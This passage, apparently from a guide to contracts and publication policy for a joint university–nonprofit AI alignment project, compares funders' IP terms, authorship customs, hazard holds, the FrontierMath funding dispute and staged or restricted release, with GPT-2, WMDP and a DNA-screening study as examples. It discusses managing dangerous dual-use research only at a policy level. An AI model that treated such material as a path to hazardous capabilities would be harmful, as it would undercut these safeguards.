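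Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has much stricter terms for its share of the same call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* requires recipients to license their work openly within three months of creating it. Code and other inventions go under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, and other intellectual property goes under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. Recipients may not file patent applications, and they must place any remaining rights, including trade secrets, in the public domain.

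These terms would please the invented project's engineer, but a six-month hold would breach them. Even a 60-day hazard review could miss the three-month deadline, because the three months start when somebody creates the work and the review starts only when somebody becomes worried. If the concern about the library arose ten weeks after the engineer wrote it, the team would have about three weeks left. The Cooperative AI Foundation's terms also require data to be freely available and findable through search engines, subject only to privacy law. If the test networks count as data, the team could not keep any of them in reserve. Applicants can refuse the conditions and remain eligible for money from the call's other funders, including the British research agency ARIA, which has its own open-licence terms.

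The British government's agreement restricts recipients less but gives the government more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose supporters include Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to the grant notice *The Alignment Project*. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose *Grant Funding Agreement* applies to the projects the department itself funds. Each party keeps its background IP, meaning what it owned before the project or developed separately from it. The recipient owns what the project creates, but DSIT gets an irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use that material in support of other projects. The licence allows the department to publish the material, sell products that contain it and pass the same rights to others.

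A recipient could therefore hold back its library for six months, and DSIT could publish it during that time. DSIT might not want to, and the publication would have to support another project. But DSIT places the main duty of confidentiality on the recipient. DSIT must obtain confidentiality undertakings before it shares the recipient's confidential information with its contractors, but no clause plainly forbids it to use its publication licence during a hold. DSIT also expects monthly performance reports. A team with a worrying result should settle early how much technical detail those reports will contain, and ask DSIT to confirm in writing that it will respect a hold.

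The licence is also oddly wide. DSIT applies it to all "IPR Material", defined as all material the recipient or its representatives produce during the funding period. On a literal reading, a university that took a grant for one mathematician would also be licensing the work of its chemists. The separate definition of background IP points to a narrower reading, since it covers work unconnected with the grant, but it settles who owns that work and does not clearly exclude it from the licence. A university lawyer would normally ask for better drafting, but AISI's *How to apply* says the agreement is standard and not negotiable. Other funders in the coalition may use different terms.

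Publication rights are less settled than ownership. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that applicants should check before sharing results (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A US university would want a firmer answer, to satisfy its own policy and protect the fundamental research exclusion. The fund is closed for now. According to *The Alignment Project*, AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 but expects further academic grants, which may well reuse the agreement.

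Under AISI's earlier *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, run with the national funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), recipients own the intellectual property they generate. They must make every reasonable effort to disseminate their findings and must release software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. Of the British terms, these suit a hazard hold best, because the project can publish by default and can ask UKRI for an exception.

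| Source of money | Who owns the results | What the funder requires or receives | Could the authors hold a result for six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, as a gift | Awardee, under its own policies | No ownership | Yes |
| DSIT grant | Recipient | Irrevocable licence to use, publish and sublicense in support of other projects | Yes, but the department could publish it first |
| AISI systemic safety grant | Recipient that generated them | Dissemination and open-source software | Safest with UKRI's written agreement |
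| Google.org, through Cooperative AI Foundation | Recipient, with open licences | Release within three months; no patent applications | No |

When two funders pay for the same work, the stricter release condition in practice applies to all of it. Google.org's terms cover what recipients create with its money. If that money pays part of the computing bill for a software library, nobody can sensibly say which lines of code it funded. The team should either accept the terms for the whole library or pay for the library from another source.

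The funders do not decide how a university and a nonprofit divide the results, so the partners have to write their own agreement. AISI leaves project partners to settle their own entitlements. It told applicants to the Alignment Project that the funding agreement is with the host organisation alone, which makes its own contracts with collaborators and bears the risk of having chosen them. Schmidt Sciences likewise prefers to pay one lead institution, which then passes money to the others.

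### Terms for an open release

For the invented project, the simplest arrangement is for the university to own the patentable method, each partner to own the code its people write, and both to license everything to the public. Apache 2.0 suits the library because each contributor also licenses any of its patents that its contribution would infringe. Some shorter open-source licences do not mention patents, so a user might worry that the university would later charge for the method. The Creative Commons Attribution licence suits the paper and the written descriptions of the test cases.

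An open-source licence cannot keep the library away from capability researchers. By the usual definition of open source, such a licence may not discriminate against any field of use, and the permission it gives is in practice permanent. The hazard review has to come first. The partners could agree to these terms before the work starts:

- *Background IP.* Each partner lists what it is bringing and allows the other to use it for the project and in anything the project releases.
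- *Licence.* Each partner hereby licenses its project code to the other, irrevocably and free of charge, with the right to release it under Apache 2.0 once any hazard review has ended.
- *Release date.* The library becomes public 30 days after the team finishes a working version, unless a review is under way or the authors have voted for a hold with a fixed end.
- *Patents.* Neither partner applies for a patent without the other's written consent, and any application must not delay release.
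- *Held material.* Neither partner licenses held code to anyone else until the hold ends.

The second term says "hereby" because of Holodniy. A partner that only promises to grant a licence later can change its mind, merge with another organisation or run out of money before granting it. The last term stops either co-owner from releasing the work alone, so a research office will read it most carefully. It should cover only code, last no longer than the authors' own hold, and leave them free to end the hold by majority vote. The export office should also see it, because the term restricts release by contract.

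The patent term needs an exception if the project uses federal money, because the university cannot promise to ignore its duties under the Bayh-Dole Act. Where Google.org's conditions apply, the partners can replace the term with a complete ban on patent applications.

### If a partner closes

The nonprofit is more likely to shut down than the university. An American charity that dissolves must pass its remaining assets on for charitable or public purposes, so the copyright in the engineer's code would probably go to another charity, which might know nothing about the project. In a bankruptcy, a trustee could sell the copyright to pay creditors. A company that trains large models would be an obvious bidder for a library with a known capability use.

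A licence already in force gives the university a much stronger position than a promise to grant one. The agreement should also name who receives the nonprofit's project IP if the nonprofit closes. The university is the natural choice for code it will have to maintain, provided the open-licence terms still bind it.

If DSIT funds the work through a grant, it treats the recipient's closure or insolvency as a default and can then stop payments and demand back some or all of the money already paid, normally within 30 days. The recipient must get consent before transferring anything it bought or improved with the grant, and must prepare a written exit plan if DSIT asks for one. If the university holds the grant and the nonprofit has already spent its share, the university remains responsible for securing repayment. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days'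 notice, and DSIT will not pay the cost of dismissing staff.

If the lead applicant moves to another university during an Alignment Project grant, AISI terminates the agreement, because the contract is with the old university. The professor's old employer would also still own the code. A present licence to each team member, for research and teaching, would let her keep using the code.

The postdoc has the most to lose from a sudden closure, since the nonprofit pays her salary and her visa probably depends on the job. The partners could require the nonprofit to deposit three or six months' salary with the university in advance. Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years of a postdoctoral post up front only if the university shows that a law or rule requires it.

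If a result is still on hold when the nonprofit closes, the nonprofit should transfer its copy of the private repository to the university, delete the remaining copies and give the authors a list of everyone who had access. Its researcher and engineer remain authors and keep their votes, even if they now work for an AI company. The hold should still end on the original date, because an administrator winding up a charity has no basis for extending it.

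## Authorship, students and outside contributors

Only authors vote on a hold, so the team has to agree on who counts as an author. Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have different conventions for deciding this.

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically and give equal credit to everyone who contributed to the main ideas. Machine-learning researchers usually put the person who did most of the work first and the supervisor last. Readers from one field can easily misjudge a byline from the other. For example, if a student whose surname begins with W proved most of a theorem, a machine-learning hiring panel that sees the student's name at the end of an alphabetical list might assume that somebody else did the work.

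*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) seems to combine the two customs. Scott Garrabrant comes first, followed by Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor in alphabetical order. Four names would fall into alphabetical order by chance only one time in 24, so the authors probably meant to single out one main contributor and leave the others unranked. All five worked at MIRI and had no mathematics department to satisfy, but a joint team could use the same order and explain it in a note on the first page.

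Alphabetical order is useful in alignment theory because contributions are hard to rank when much of the work goes into finding the right definitions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), for example, studies procedures that estimate a quantity from a set of arguments about it. One of its definitions adapts a standard law of probability and requires a procedure's current estimate to equal its prediction of the estimate it would give with more arguments. Someone who suggests a condition like this at a whiteboard may have done more for a paper than the person who writes out the proofs, and the two would struggle to agree on a ranking.

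It is less clear whether the engineer should be an author. A mathematician might only thank someone who tested a theorem on small networks, while a machine-learning researcher would expect to make that person an author. If the engineer is not an author of the theorem paper, four authors would vote on a hold instead of five, and they could tie. The simplest solution is to write two papers, one on the theorem with alphabetical authors and one on the library and test cases with the engineer first. The agreement should name the five people who vote on holds, whichever paper they are on.

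### Forum posts and journal papers

A nonprofit gets most of the benefit of a result as soon as its researchers post it on a forum, because the people the nonprofit wants to reach read that forum. The same post does little for an academic career, because readers comment on it but no referee checks the proof. A postdoc with four good posts and no papers would struggle to find a permanent job in a mathematics department.

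The team can write up the same result more than once, since a busy referee is much more likely to finish a short version. *Logical Induction* runs to well over 100 pages, most of them proofs and appendices, and MIRI also offered an abridged version. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) then presented the central idea in a short paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, with the authors in the same order. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

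In the invented project, the student and postdoc should have a manuscript ready to submit on the day the nonprofit posts the result, because mathematics journals can take a year or more to referee a paper. The hazard review should be finished before the result is posted, since posting makes the theorem as public as journal publication would.

### What a hold costs the student and the postdoc

Stanford University does not accept a secret thesis for a degree. Students there should not begin thesis research if, when they set the topic, there is "any substantial possibility" that the thesis will be secret. The student in the invented project would have met this requirement because they chose the topic months before anyone worried about the theorem. A second student who joined afterwards to study the best order for training data would probably not meet it, because everyone would already know that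 the authors might withhold the results.

Stanford also disregards scholarly work in appointment and promotion decisions unless the work can be examined by its entire Advisory Board, a faculty body that reviews these decisions. Showing the proof to one trusted reader would not be enough. The rule covers appointments, so it would affect the postdoc if she applied to Stanford from another university. The authors could let the whole board read the theorem in confidence, but that would add several people who might leak it, and few of them are likely to have the expertise to judge it.

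Stanford bars students and trainees from projects with long publication delays, while Arizona State University relies more on consent. Under Arizona State's policy on proprietary research, revised in March 2026, students may take part if they know about possible limits on disclosure and agree to them. Before the university accepts the contract, the principal investigator must also confirm that its terms will not harm any participant's ability to publish. Arizona State wrote these rules to protect companies' confidential information, but a team could adapt them for a hazard hold. But consent is a weak safeguard when the student needs the professor to sign the thesis and write a letter of recommendation. Stanford's ban protects students better, even though it excludes some who would have joined willingly.

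Suppose the collaborators withhold the invented theorem for a year from 1 October. The professor has tenure and can wait. The nonprofit's researcher loses some public recognition, but their employer knows what they did. If the collaborators also withhold the library, the engineer has no public code from the project to show a future employer, but may have other work to show.

The postdoc loses far more, because mathematics departments do most of their hiring once a year, with applications due in the autumn. A one-year hold could weaken her applications in two rounds. In the first, she couldn't show anyone her best result. In the second, the theorem would have only just come out, too late for a journal to have accepted it. A six-month hold from January to July would do much less damage, and the authors should check the hiring calendar before they choose an end date.

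The student may have to submit a thesis without its main theorem or postpone the degree. If another group publishes the theorem in the eighth month, the private repository will show that the team had it first, but other researchers will mostly cite the published paper. Under the majority rule, three co-authors could impose this on the student. The agreement should therefore let the student submit a thesis containing the theorem on an agreed date, whatever the other co-authors decide. If the nonprofit can't accept that, the student should have a different thesis topic from the start.

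The nonprofit could compensate the postdoc for a possible hold by giving her a longer contract at the beginning, whether or not the authors ever withhold anything. This would be better than extending her contract for as long as a hold lasts, because the prospect of another year's salary would give her a financial reason to vote for a hold.

### Outside contributors and FrontierMath

Outsiders can contribute to alignment theory without joining anyone's project. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which is about predicting a simple network's average output without running it on many random inputs, ends with a list of open problems. Some are about very deep or very narrow networks, and others are about whether the same approach works for Boolean circuits, cellular automata or the permanent of a matrix. A computer scientist who solves the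 circuit problem alone can publish the answer without consulting anyone.

Outsiders who contribute parts of a larger product have much less control, as the mathematicians who worked on FrontierMath discovered. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and Our World in Data reports that only 12 of them are public.

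*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or use common online services for writing papers and running code. The post's author thought most of them expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private, with only Epoch running the test. A commenter recalled job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem.

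OpenAI had commissioned the work. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Four earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned the company. The post's author believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder or revealing how much of the dataset OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have refused to sign unless it could tell its contributors. OpenAI's agreement not to train models on the problems was only verbal.

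Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Besiroglu had cited the holdout set as a safeguard, but Epoch was still finalising the set when it published this explanation.

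Besiroglu and Epoch gave slightly different accounts of the secrecy. Epoch said that its contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The accounts are consistent if the contract kept only OpenAI's identity and data access secret, in which case Epoch could have given every mathematician at least a partial warning. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that it had disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked about it.

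Some people on the forum thought the arrangement could speed up AI development. A developer that has the whole test can run it repeatedly on small experimental models and keep whatever changes raise the score, which is far more useful than a single score for a finished model. A mathematician who took part to warn the public about dangerous abilities might therefore have helped a company develop them. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. One participant found this plausible because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3.

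Another commenter objected only to the concealment, not to OpenAI's money or its access to the solutions. This is the best-supported complaint, because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI did with the problems. The mathematicians gave up their freedom to discuss their own work, most without knowing whom the secrecy served. They may also have worked for less than they would have charged OpenAI, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit.

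Epoch contacted the contributors individually and promised to tell future ones about industry funding and data access before they took part. By June 2025 it had also promised to keep ownership of its later benchmarks, offer AI companies equitable access to them, and name the funders of each one at release. OpenAI was still the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, including a harder tier that was being prepared. Sevilla acknowledged that this had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores.

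Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of at least $70,000, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving to improve FrontierMath. Commissions aren't donations, so a prospective contributor should also ask about paying clients.

### Authorship for a question

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, recruited contributors more openly for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) named the company as the prize sponsor and said that the benchmark would be public. The top 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could choose to be a co-author, and people with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list.

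Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the leading models of the time could not answer correctly. About 13,000 succeeded and went to human reviewers, and the organisers published 2,500. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, counts nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Even if every prize had gone to a published question, nearly four in five published questions would have earned their writers only co-authorship.

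A contributor's place in the author list may not be worth much. The preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the organisers and contributors individually at the front. The *Nature* version lists three groups in the byline and puts individual names at the end. Daron Anderson is first among the contributors in the preprint and fourth in *Nature*. One contributor, who had 14 questions accepted, describes the experience on a personal page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The paper gave this person an Erdős number of 3 (three steps of co-authorship from the mathematician Paul Erdős) through another contributor, Richard Stanley, though Stanley and this person may never have worked together. A promotion committee would learn more from a statement that the candidate wrote 14 questions, but the *Nature* paper describes individual contributions only in general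 terms.

Ranking people by accepted questions also rewards quantity, and the reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full. After auditing and revising the dataset, the organisers estimated that experts would still disagree with 15.4% of the public set, and considered this normal for a benchmark of this kind.

The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* require entrants to confirm that they own the copyright in their questions, are not disclosing anyone's confidential information, and know of no conflicting duty to an employer. The engineer in the invented project could not safely confirm this for a question written at work, because the nonprofit would own the copyright. The terms do not expressly transfer copyright to the organisers or license them to use the questions. A court might well infer permission, since entrants clearly expected publication, but a one-sentence licence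 would have removed the doubt.

The organisers kept some questions private to check whether models had memorised the public ones. People whose questions stayed private could still receive prizes and authorship. The contributor with 14 accepted questions had two in the private set. After the first release, the organisers created a second private set from new submissions.

| | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
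|---|---|---|
| Contributors | More than 60 mathematicians | Nearly 1,000 experts |
| Reward | Reportedly $300–$1,000 per problem; authorship for some | Optional authorship for any accepted question; up to 550 prizes |
| When contributors learned who was paying | Often only after OpenAI announced o3 | In the call for questions |
| Ownership | OpenAI | No express transfer in the terms |
| Held back | All but 12 problems from the public; solutions to 50 from OpenAI | Private sets of questions |

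Humanity's Last Exam gave AI developers more than FrontierMath did, since any developer can download 2,500 questions and their answers. Someone who fears faster AI progress could reasonably object to both projects. But contributors to Humanity's Last Exam knew in advance that their questions could become public, so they could decide whether to take part.

Questions submitted to public benchmarks can reveal a result that a team has put on hold. Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions based on unpublished research. If a postdoc submitted a question whose answer depended on a withheld theorem, the organisers might publish enough for a capable reader to reconstruct the theorem. A hold should therefore cover benchmark questions as well as papers, code and talks.

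### Terms to settle before anyone contributes

The core team should decide on author order, voting rights, the student's thesis date and the length of the postdoc's contract when it signs the project agreement. Outside contributors need a shorter document. Suppose the nonprofit invites 20 mathematicians to design more networks that might fool the library, and plans to keep half of the networks in reserve. Before any of them starts work, it should give them written answers to these questions:

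- Who is paying for the project, including any company that funds the nonprofit's share?
- Who can see the networks and the explanations of how they work, and can the nonprofit give anyone else access later?
- Who will own each network, under what licence will it appear, and may its designer reuse it?
- How long does confidentiality last, and what may contributors tell their employers in the meantime?
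- What earns authorship, how will the paper order the names, and do networks kept in reserve count equally?
- If the funding or access changes, can contributors withdraw unreleased work or remove their names?

A contributor who changes jobs may need to mention the work on a CV before the nonprofit releases it. The confidentiality agreement should let contributors disclose at least their name, the project's name and the number of networks accepted. It should also set an end date for confidentiality, and the university's research office should see it before students or staff sign.

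If a funder insists on anonymity, the nonprofit should normally refuse the money. A university like Stanford would reject the contract anyway. A nonprofit working alone could accept the condition only if every contributor knew before starting that an unnamed AI company was paying and what that company could see.

If a developer promises not to train on the reserve networks, the promise should be in writing and should also rule out using them to compare experimental models. Outsiders would still have trouble checking whether the developer had kept its promise, as one FrontierMath contributor pointed out. The nonprofit can avoid relying on the promise by keeping the reserve networks itself and running the tests for the developer.

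## Choosing between full, delayed, partial and restricted release

A team can publish most of a project and hold part of it back, for example by keeping some test networks in reserve. It can also publish everything after a fixed delay, release weaker versions before stronger ones, leave out a component, or publish a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. Under restricted access, it releases the work only to vetted people who accept conditions of use. None of these options is likely to prevent misuse permanently, but Partnership on AI recommends them as ways to make misuse harder and allow time to prepare for it.

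The table compares them for a project at a university with rules like Stanford's.

| Option | What it protects | Cost to replication | Who runs it, and for how long | Fit with the university's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Everything, until the date | Outsiders can check nothing until then | Authors, for weeks or months | Good if the authors choose it |
| Staged release | The stronger versions, for a while | Outsiders can test only the weaker versions | Whoever holds the later versions, usually for months | Good if the authors set the schedule; poor if a partner can stop the next stage |
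| Leaving out a component | The missing part | Others must rebuild that part | Authors decide once, but someone has to store it | Good if the authors choose what to omit |
| Harmless substitute | The original material | Others can repeat the work only on the substitute | Authors, mostly before release | Good |
| Restricted access | Material, from people who fail the vetting | Approved users can check it; nobody else can | A custodian with staff, often for years | Hard for the university to run, and hard for some users to accept |

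### Waiting for a date or a repair

Partnership on AI suggests that a team delaying publication might announce a release date in advance, wait for an event such as another group nearing the same result, or wait until someone has put protections in place. Only an announced date gives a university a definite limit to approve, though the authors can still add an event that would bring the date forward.

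Delaying publication until protections are in place makes most sense when someone can repair the weakness. In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, wrote a report on a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with the industry on tests and repairs. The researchers told manufacturers worldwide around July 2024, posted a preprint that December and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

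In an interview for Microsoft Research, Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team had written the paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Some of that was ordinary peer review, but the wait would have taken up almost all of a two-year postdoc contract.

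The invented theorem can't be patched the way software can. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally warns the company that maintains the program before telling the public. AI researchers often don't know whom to warn, as Partnership on AI points out. In this project they do, but a warning doesn't help, because the AI developers who could act on it are the people the nonprofit's researcher is worried about. A delay would give the engineer time to run the tests, and a fixed release date is enough for that.

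Holding back a paper would also put the authors' credit at risk. Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from the file. Nobody can recover the paper from the hash, but once the authors release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed on the earlier date. Unlike a private repository, this does not require trusting whoever runs the server. The authors should add some random text to the manuscript before computing the hash. If they hashed only a one-line theorem, a rival could try plausible guesses until one matched.

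A hash shows that the authors had a manuscript but not that the proof is correct. Partnership on AI also sketches a scheme in which the authors submit the paper as usual, ask the journal to delay publication after accepting it, and keep a log of such papers to show employers. This would be more useful to the postdoc, because a hiring committee would know that referees had approved the theorem. But a mathematics journal would probably still be refereeing the paper when a six-month hold ended, and the editor and referees might also leak it.

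### GPT-2 and its university partners

The best-known staged release in AI is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest version in February, the next in May, a third in August and the largest in November.

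OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, made its own decisions about releasing GPT-2, but it gave four outside partners early access. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's text. The partners signed a legal agreement, used a secure interface to the larger models, or did both.

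According to OpenAI's published summary of the agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI its manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This is close to the veto that the nonprofit requests in the hypothetical project. Stanford and Oregon would refuse that veto under their present policies, though Oregon's policy dates only from 2022. A partner that used only the interface may never have signed the agreement.

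Some of the other terms would also trouble a research office. Partners had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was small. Partners also had to report on their research every four weeks and could not pass the model to anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the negotiations were extensive and that they found no standard form to suit everyone. They would have preferred to vet each participant once and give them access to several models on the same terms.

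During the nine months, OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums but little sign that they could carry it out. OpenAI attributed the discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of its first announcement. If that is right, the announcement attracted some of the attention OpenAI wanted to avoid. OpenAI could not easily monitor governments or sophisticated criminal groups, so its reassuring evidence is mostly about less skilled people.

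A student at the Technical University of Munich also rebuilt the model and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, three months before OpenAI released its largest version. OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far such efforts had progressed.

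The delay gave the partners time to produce useful evidence. Cornell, for example, studied how well people could detect the generated text and reported diminishing returns from larger models. But the lack of visible misuse does not show that staging prevented any, because people were not visibly misusing the public versions either.

Staging also requires keeping the later versions secure until their release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Research into a system's effects on society generally takes at least weeks, so such an early leak removes most of the reason for staging.

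### Filtering and substitutes in WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, tests whether a language model has knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Researchers also use it to study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) announced 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety and another nonprofit, SecureBio, worked on the benchmark with Scale AI and researchers from more than a dozen universities, including Berkeley, MIT and Harvard.

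Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. The WMDP benchmark therefore substitutes harmless questions about material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The researchers immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with export controls.

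*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that the benchmark has about 1,270 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, which implies that checking them took more than 3,300 extra judgements.

In effect, each expert could veto a question. If each of the five authors on a single paper had a veto, they would block harmless results far too often. A wrong veto does much less harm in a benchmark, because thousands of other questions remain.

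Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set and used them to test whether the public questions were a good substitute. They tested two language models before and after unlearning, and each time the scores on the private and public questions were similar. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%; guessing would give 25%. If the public questions had been a poor substitute, the model could have lost the public answers and kept the private ones. Two models are a small sample, and nobody can repeat the comparison without the private set, but a joint team could use the same method on its own material.

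The collection of biology papers that the authors used for unlearning is also shared under conditions. Anyone can look up a published paper, but the collection shows which ones matter. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety share it through a request form. Applicants name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the collection on without permission. They are invited to write in if they have received nothing within 24 hours, so the vetting is probably light.

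Even light vetting leaves a record of who has the material. A researcher quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) wants risky biological data to be available to legitimate researchers but not to anonymous downloaders. She also complains that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some guess what to leave out of training. Leaving data out has limited effect if they stay online, because someone else can train the finished model on them.

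WMDP was still in use in May 2026. *Distinguishable Deletion* lists sizes for it that add up to about 3,670 questions, nearly 500 fewer than originally announced. If the missing questions had turned out to be dangerous, anyone who had already downloaded the longer version would still have had them after they were removed.

### Vetting the users

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures how well an AI system can help with practical laboratory work. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style tests miss the troubleshooting skills that scientists pick up from colleagues, so a substitute made of textbook questions would have missed them too.

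SecureBio gives the dataset free to organisations with a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety, including AI developers, universities and government agencies, subject to export restrictions. Companies still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a new model with human experts, who scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images. It reports 279 questions in the full benchmark, 43 fewer than in 2025. Readers without access to the dataset cannot tell what changed or check whether the remaining questions are good.

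An established laboratory can easily show a record of relevant work, but a student working alone may have none. The larger problem for the invented project is that these terms would admit the wrong people. A big AI company with a safety team would easily qualify and could then use the theorem to train models more cheaply. The terms make sense if the danger is an unskilled person with bad intentions.

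The *Science* paper on DNA screening was released on more elaborate terms. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from Microsoft, DNA manufacturers, the research organisation Battelle and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The authors had consulted widely about what to publish and received contradictory advice. They left some sensitive details out of the manuscript they submitted, and the journal's reviewers asked to see those details. The authors then proposed that IBBIS hold the details and decide who could see them, and *Science* agreed. Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

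The withheld material has three tiers: sensitive data, the same data with test results, and the working software. To decide what belonged in them, the authors asked how much each item would add to what someone could already do with public tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that this comparison let them publish more. The final paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out.

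Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Alexanian expects most legitimate researchers to qualify. If the committee refuses someone, it tells them why and lets them respond, which makes it harder to turn people away out of habit or rivalry.

The restrictions have no fixed end, but IBBIS can lift them if the risk declines, and a trusted successor would take over if IBBIS could not continue. The authors also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. A small alignment project is unlikely to be able to fund a similar endowment. If 50 people apply each year and each application takes three hours, the custodian needs nearly four weeks of staff time a year, in addition to any costs for secure storage or legal advice.

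IBBIS was only beginning to pilot the process in October 2025, so more is known about its design than its results. It suits authors whose main findings are public and whose sensitive details can be separated from them. But if a Stanford group wanted to build a project around the restricted data, promising confidentiality could conflict with Stanford's rule against research that depends on confidential information. Some of the people best able to check the work might therefore have to decline access.

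### Which options can work for a theorem

Most of these cases concern data and models. Authors can remove some questions from a dataset without losing the rest, and a large model is expensive to rebuild even for someone who has read how it works. A theorem, by contrast, may fit on one line, and once a good mathematician knows it is true, finding a proof becomes much easier.

Publishing the statement and withholding the proof would protect the wrong part. A developer who trusts the authors can use the statement without reading the proof, while referees need the proof to check the statement. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can convince someone that a statement has a proof without revealing the proof, but they don't help here because that person still has to know the statement.

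Staged release has a similar problem. The team could publish the theorem for very simple networks first and keep the general version for later, but the simple case would reveal which quantity to measure and roughly why it matters. Other mathematicians would start generalising it immediately, and they would need mainly skill and time, rather than the large amount of computing power required to rebuild GPT-2.

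A weaker theorem is a more promising substitute. Suppose the full result is that a network will jump in ability whenever a certain quantity *Q* rises above a threshold *c*, and only then. It has two halves:

- if *Q* > *c*, a jump will happen;
- if *Q* ≤ *c*, no jump will happen.

The team could publish only the second half, with a complete proof that anyone can check. A developer needs that half to know when it is safe to continue training. The first half guarantees that raising *Q* far enough will cause a jump, so it is more useful to someone trying to cause one.

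Publishing only the second half of the theorem would probably delay an ambitious developer by months at most. That half implies that no jump can happen until *Q* exceeds *c*, so the developer would know to try raising *Q*, and one experiment might show that this is enough. Omitting the first half removes only the guarantee that it is enough, and perhaps some details of how to raise *Q*. A safety team would also want the first half, since without it the developer doesn't know whether a high *Q* is a real alarm or a false one.

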